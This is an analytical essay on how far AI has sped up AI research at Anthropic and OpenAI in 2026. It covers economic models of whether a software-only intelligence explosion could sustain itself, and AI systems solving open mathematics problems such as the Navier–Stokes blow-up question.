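Anthropic's figures on its use of AI are more dramatic than METR's. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* lists other figures from the company. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. By Anthropic's count, AI led 1% of the company's research work in March 2026 and 26% in August.

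OpenAI published a report on the same subject in September 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces its chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Spending was close to zero in February, reached about $150 in June and climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

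None of these numbers measures how much sooner the next model will arrive. The OpenAI chart measures how much work the agents did, but much of that work could have had little value. Anthropic itself writes that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Staff estimates don't help much in measuring the speedup. In a March 2026 survey, the median Anthropic respondent reported a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI tools help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considers this very unlikely. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system in October, some answers were as high as 12 times.

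METR gave those polls little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in its May review of an earlier Anthropic report. In METR's own trial in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up may be no more reliable.

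### From eight times the code to faster research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how much research eight times the code might represent. He started with a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI helps only with coding. Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 (8^½) times as much output per researcher.

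That is more than the doubling that Amdahl's law would allow, because Kwa assumes that researchers can substitute easily produced code for other work, for instance by testing ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Anthropic's figures give some reason to prefer Kwa's assumption. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much.

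Kwa then asked how the answer changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input cannot replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
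| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time to that work, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to still produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they will be coding nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. AI probably helps most with the code that matters least, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, code written with AI was perhaps 1.8 times as long, and correcting for that would lower the estimate to about 2. Kwa has also seen colleagues build things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws diagrams of a project's tasks. His central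 estimate is about 2.5, and he says that others at METR disagree with him.

Research speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, in which the pace of research is (speed of labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers working 2.5 times as fast would raise the pace of research about 1.7 times. To double it, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. On these assumptions, the eightfold increase in code speeds up research only about 1.7 times, though ten years of progress would then take about six.

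Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its progress rose during 2026. In April it described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress, with the gains in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the public version of its August report, it said the effect was not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that more likely too high than too low, and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning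 threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The 80% guess is the weakest part of METR's assessment. METR said it had no decisive evidence on the point, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. The guess also applies only to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, and Anthropic credited human research for the upward bend in its index at the time of Mythos Preview.

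Economist Karthik Tadepalli replied in November that growth in research compute explains much of the speed-up and reduces AI's share to less than half. METR was already confident that faster growth in the scale of training had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli was referring to the compute researchers use to test ideas before they commit to a large training run.

By Greenblatt's formula, if Anthropic's researchers had twice as much compute for experiments as the earlier trend would have given them, that alone would make research about 1.4 times as fast. AI would then have to add only another factor of 1.4 to reach METR's 1.9. Anthropic could probably afford that much compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money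 for compute.

The two views differ less on how much AI has sped up research so far than on what they imply about the future. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its original level. If it accounts for less than half, that figure falls below about 1.5. If the speedup comes mainly from better AI, faster research within the laboratory can produce still better AI, which speeds up research again. If it comes mainly from compute, further acceleration also depends on customer spending and chip production, and will slow if either does. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but on Tadepalli's account that forecast depends on the chip supply continuing to grow.

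Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had raised a more general objection in September. He argued that delegating tasks, automating processes and speeding up progress are different things. A researcher can have an AI write a script while people still run the project. A company can automate a whole process without getting better models any sooner, if something else limits progress.

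METR's findings support Narayanan on the first two points. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI delegate a great deal to AI systems, but METR reported that these systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently. Anthropic's remark in April about engineering and judgement fits the same pattern. Narayanan's objection makes the figure of 80% harder to defend, but it does not undermine the figure of 1.9, because METR measured faster progress from the models' test results, not from the amount of code or the number of delegated tasks. The findings also suggest that research can speed up before it is fully automated, while people still run every important process.

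### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that really came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be 1.39. A probability of one half would give a loss of 0.69.

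In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought it more urgent for the industry to have shared safety measures.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical model's chance of predicting the right token used to improve by about 2% a year and now improves by about 17%.

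The earlier rate was very low, so a sevenfold increase does not mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Any return to normal pretraining would look like a sharp acceleration after such a pause.

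OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company then solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that its human researchers had accumulated, and trained successively larger models on compute it had not been able to use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared almost exactly where the loss curve bends, which fits gw's account. AI may also have helped, but the loss record alone is not evidence that it did.

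Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how it was measured. OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain such a large change.

Loss also captures only part of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve in December. The curve also falls over time, but Kaplan pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

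In 2026 the mismatch between loss and capability went the other way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while two capability indexes, including Epoch's, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A sevenfold change in loss has led to far less than a sevenfold change in measured ability.

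Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has inferred something similar from AI's successes in mathematics. Large training runs would still take time. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and the largest runs usually last three or four. If AI did all the other work instantly, the interval would shrink by a fifth to a half. To progress faster than that, OpenAI would have to shorten the runs, overlap them, or get a bigger improvement from each one.

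## An intelligence explosion with no new chips: whether it could sustain itself

Extra chips may account for much of the recent speedup at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the supply of chips grows only as fast as companies can build factories and data centres. A software-only intelligence explosion would not have to wait for new chips. AI systems would find better algorithms and training data, which would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, and those researchers would find the next improvements. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI already does all AI research and asked whether progress would then speed up or fade away.

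### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Chan and colleagues estimate that this scenario would start with at least millions of AI researchers. They base the estimate on OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI model generates roughly 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

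Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research work a given set of chips can do, and let E be the total amount of research labour. Economists commonly write the rate of improvement as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed team would improve the software by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

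Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. The ratio is also the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, doubling the effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient. That supports 2.8 times as many AI researchers, more than the next doubling of effort requires.

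Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. With the values swapped, it takes 1.19 times as long. The table compares these cases, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace Chan and colleagues use for current software progress.

| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
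| 5 | 32 times | 16 months | 22.5 months | 33 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 23 months | 45 months | 9 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 27 months | 7.5 years | 61 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 28 months. That cannot happen in practice, since Ord showed that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. But those limits may be distant. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and 10 million billion after full automation, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

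A loop with r below 1 could also start with a large burst. Suppose automation increases research labour a thousandfold overnight, as it would if millions of AI researchers joined a few thousand people. With λ at 0.5, as in the last column of the table, progress would become 32 times as fast and the first doubling of efficiency would take about four days. Each later doubling would take 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the pace would fall back to its level before automation after 20 doublings, or about two years. On this simple model, even a fading loop could make software a million times as efficient. But the model includes only labour, and adding compute changes the result a great deal.

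### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill compared how fast research effort grew in a field of AI, measured by its publications, with how fast the field's software improved, measured by the drop in compute needed for the same performance. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and for computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values at which the loop would fade.

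Chan and colleagues averaged the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast as now within about a year and a half.

That timing depends on the values of λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, whereas most models assume that researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. With the same r but a λ of 0.75, the tenfold acceleration would take about two and a half years.

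Counting publications in one field also misses ideas that came from another. Modern language models, for example, depend on a technique first developed for recognising images. If research effort across all the relevant fields grew more slowly than publications on language, the true r is higher than the estimate. But the estimates also come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some of the improvement they attribute to researchers may have required the extra chips. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

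Ho and Whitfill's second method counts compute as a research input. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so the method gives it two-thirds of the weight. Weighted this way, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is just below 1, at about 0.96.

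The loop weakens further when only labour can grow. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and its quantity stays fixed, doubling labour raises research effort only 1.26-fold, the cube root of two. This divides every estimate of r by three, so even the highest falls to 0.6. A thousandfold increase in labour would also speed up progress only about threefold at first, instead of 32-fold, and progress would slow to its original pace once efficiency had grown sevenfold.

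Whether a software-only explosion looks likely therefore depends less on the historical record than on what compute contributes to research.

### Whether AI labour can make up for missing compute

Dividing r by three still relies on the assumption that a company short of compute can always go faster by adding labour. Many sceptics think compute is a firmer constraint, because once AI researchers had designed every experiment as well as possible, additional researchers could only wait for the same machines.

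Economists describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is above zero and complements if it is below zero. Suppose K is 1, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches (1/2)^(−5) = 32. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as at the start.

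| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | no limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and a well-known study of American manufacturing found −0.4. If AI research resembles manufacturing, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed it up only about sixfold. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow again once the speedup neared that limit.

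Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide. Economists estimated them from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it many thousandfold. The figures also cover only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become cleverer and faster too. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. He adds that estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, probably because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. This may take a factory decades, but fast-thinking AI systems might need only weeks.

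His main argument is that algorithms that are twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so better software would increase both inputs. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and those grow with the models. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the world could run fewer of these near-frontier experiments. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute.

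This shows that progress doesn't need a constant number of near-frontier experiments. But total compute was growing rapidly throughout that decade, so it doesn't show that progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's other main reason for rejecting the low ceilings is that they seem implausible to him, given how many ways he and the researchers he consulted could think of to use abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would then matter little until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But compute could matter sooner, since the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three in the table at a thousandfold increase in labour.

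Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts both chips and software efficiency, could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. In the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guessed there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years' worth.

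### Two opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the manufacturing figures with data on AI companies. They first worked out the conditions for an explosion, which depend on how easily labour can replace compute. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If ρ is exactly zero, it requires that r multiplied by labour's share of research exceed 1. If labour and compute are complements, AI labour cannot sustain an explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set one off alone.

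They then looked at how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should have shifted strongly towards compute, and the size of the shift gives the elasticity of substitution. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

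The first version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second allowed for the size of each company's largest models and counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more labour would be useless without more experiments. The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Models grew so quickly that testing an idea at close to full size became more expensive even relative to researchers' rising pay.

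Neither number is very reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of the compute used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second result, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Another estimate is that OpenAI used nine-tenths of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only a tenth for final training runs. The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn about large models from small ones, and that question is still useful.

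Some evidence suggests that small experiments often can't replace large ones. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not have just scaled them up from smaller versions. Another study found that pretraining methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another explanation, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found different methods. The historical record can't show whether they would have, because compute never stopped growing.

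### A million researchers at once

Setting compute aside, extra researchers always help in the standard equation. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by only 1.4, but it does so whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this cannot be right. He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results.

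AI research has similar sequences. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run proportionally. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine what they learn. Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. How much a growing workforce helps depends on how fast these tools improve.

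- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard condition on r still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology it is working on, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate.

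AI researchers have some advantages over human ones. A new copy starts with everything the original knows, and copies can exchange code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But he notes that copies of one model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

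This point matters a lot for the opening burst, which relies on a thousandfold increase in labour being useful at once. Trammell doesn't claim that limits on parallel work will prevent an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast the tools improve, and he thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past.

Training time is a related problem. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, once progress reaches ten times today's pace, efficiency doubles about every two weeks, while the longest training runs take three months or more. A model could therefore be more than six doublings out of date by the time its training finished. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

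### Tasks that still need people

Eth and Davidson assumed that AI had already fully automated research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asked whether progress could accelerate while people still did a shrinking share of the work. He objected to how the standard equation adds up research labour, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

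Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research can go no faster than people finish the tasks that AI can't do. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

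Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work people still do. He attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to compute. He calculates a return on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

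The return on efficiency, which corresponds to r, is only 1.07, because software efficiency has grown barely faster than research staff. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input, and 49% produced an explosion. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, most of which is poor. The simulations are more useful for finding out which inputs matter. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

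The 49% also doesn't account for the compute objection, because Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers. He based the growth of research inputs on staff numbers alone. If he had given compute for experiments the same weight as Ho and Whitfill did, the return on efficiency would have fallen from 1.07 to about 0.8, and most of the simulations that produced an explosion would probably not have produced one.

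His figure for capability may also be too generous. It depends on the assumptions that research tasks are difficult only because they are long, and that longer horizons will eventually cover nearly everything. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits how much useful work they do. If AI doesn't acquire these abilities, completing longer well-defined tasks would not make up for their absence.

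Partial automation could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose half the cost of training goes into a process that AI is good at improving, and half into one that it can't improve. Progress may accelerate for a while, but Amdahl's law again applies, and the total cost can never fall below half its original level. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the programs that control a chip already use 50% of its capacity, perfecting them can only double its output.

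Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop that sustains itself but does little for anyone outside it. The loop requires only that AI get better at finding algorithms that make AI better at finding algorithms. It might spread to other work that computers can check easily, such as programming and parts of mathematics, while AI improved slowly at work with less clear results. An intelligence explosion limited in this way would not be enough to bring about utopia.

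### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether today's partly automated loop could accelerate without more chips or people. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research, the percentage by which one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, and the number of points AI gains from more efficient software. They set the first at 1 and derived the third from the historical relation between compute and the index. With these figures, a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

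Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which comes to 9% a point over those 16 points. The loop therefore falls short of sustaining itself even on a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. Thomas Kwa more cautiously estimates that AI has made research about 1.7 times as fast, after allowing for compute. That is a gain of only about 3% a point, which would make the loop four to five times too weak.

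*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, is also sceptical about AI that improves itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's position as that an explosion is not imminent, which is a weaker claim than that it can't happen.

The shortfall could shrink quickly. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is a tenfold increase. That faster rate alone would lower the required gain from 15% per point to about 7%. The gain per point is also rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the past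 two years is therefore a poor guide to the gain at a company whose AI does nearly all the research, the case Eth and Davidson had in mind.

The researcher Ege Erdil allows for both outcomes. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation was 2040. The two figures are compatible if an early explosion is possible but it is more likely that some tasks will resist automation for a long time. Erdil had earlier helped estimate the returns to research on chess programs, and the estimate of r was 0.83.

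Other forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. An AI could build its own successor without progress speeding up if each successor took as long to build as the last or brought a smaller gain.

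### Experiments that would decide

Most of these disagreements depend on a few quantities that researchers could measure. The most important is how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. A company could have its AI agents search for better training methods using a thousandth of its usual compute, then test the best ones in a full-sized run. If the methods that work best at small scale also work best at large scale, much of the compute objection fails. If their ranking changes, more AI researchers would soon need more chips.

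A second experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill proposed varying the compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the labour too, and using AI agents in place of people to make this cheaper. They also suggest an even cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be holding research back much at present, though it could still become a bottleneck if labour increased far more.

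Trammell proposes setting larger and larger groups of agents to work on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model as cheaply as possible, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start repeating one another's work, and whether better coordination raises that limit.

Tadepalli thinks the most valuable thing to measure is how fast the software efficiency of frontier models is improving. He calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his simulations, more than all his other inputs together. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, and outsiders know little about the compute that went into models released since 2024. Companies could also report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would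 show how much weight to give compute.

The full-scale test is the hardest to arrange because it needs as much computing power as training a frontier model. Only a handful of companies could run it, and each would have to divert that capacity from building its next product.

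## Mathematics in 2026: progress where no experiments are needed

Mathematics is the best place to see what fast thinking can achieve without experiments, because a careful reader or, increasingly, a computer can check a proof. Testing an idea about AI training can take months and a data centre full of chips. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but people's understanding of the solutions advanced much more slowly.

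### From school competitions to open problems

AI models improved at mathematics very quickly. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried or whose solutions had already been published in another form.

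In February the blog Computational Complexity (2026) still compared AI to an early-career graduate student, good at searching the literature and exploring known concepts. Fields Medalist Martin Hairer thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. In May an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n dots can lie exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems.

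Training explains part of this progress. A model can attempt a huge number of problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and learn from those. Few other subjects have so many practice problems with solutions that can be checked so reliably.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

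∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite in a finite time. A solver could prove either that flows with no outside force always stay smooth (versions A and B of the problem) or that some smooth force can make a flow break down (versions C and D).

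OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and calculate the force it would need by moving every other term to one side of the equation, but that force normally goes to infinity too, which the rules forbid. OpenAI's agents found a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, in which the enormous terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

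The search began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and some easier questions, giving different versions of the problems to different groups of agents. One of the easier questions was whether a fluid without viscosity, described by the Euler equations, can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that it can.

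The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and shared the most useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic.

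The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the rate Chan and colleagues used for AI research, that is about 1,000 working years of human effort, though much of it must have gone into dead ends. Willison calculates that all the tokens the agents wrote, on every problem, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, which is cheap for a question that had been open for about 90 years.

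Solving a famous problem advances science, but it doesn't always lead to advances in the physical world. The practical benefit here is small. Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers already know from experience what computer models of fluids can and can't do. An answer either way would not radically change weather forecasting.

### The dispute over credit

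The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had worked privately, with a lot of help from AI, and proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Their strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explained that it starts with a known flow and adds a small, rapidly varying correction in one place. The slower flow amplifies the correction exponentially until it takes over, and then the next correction is added.

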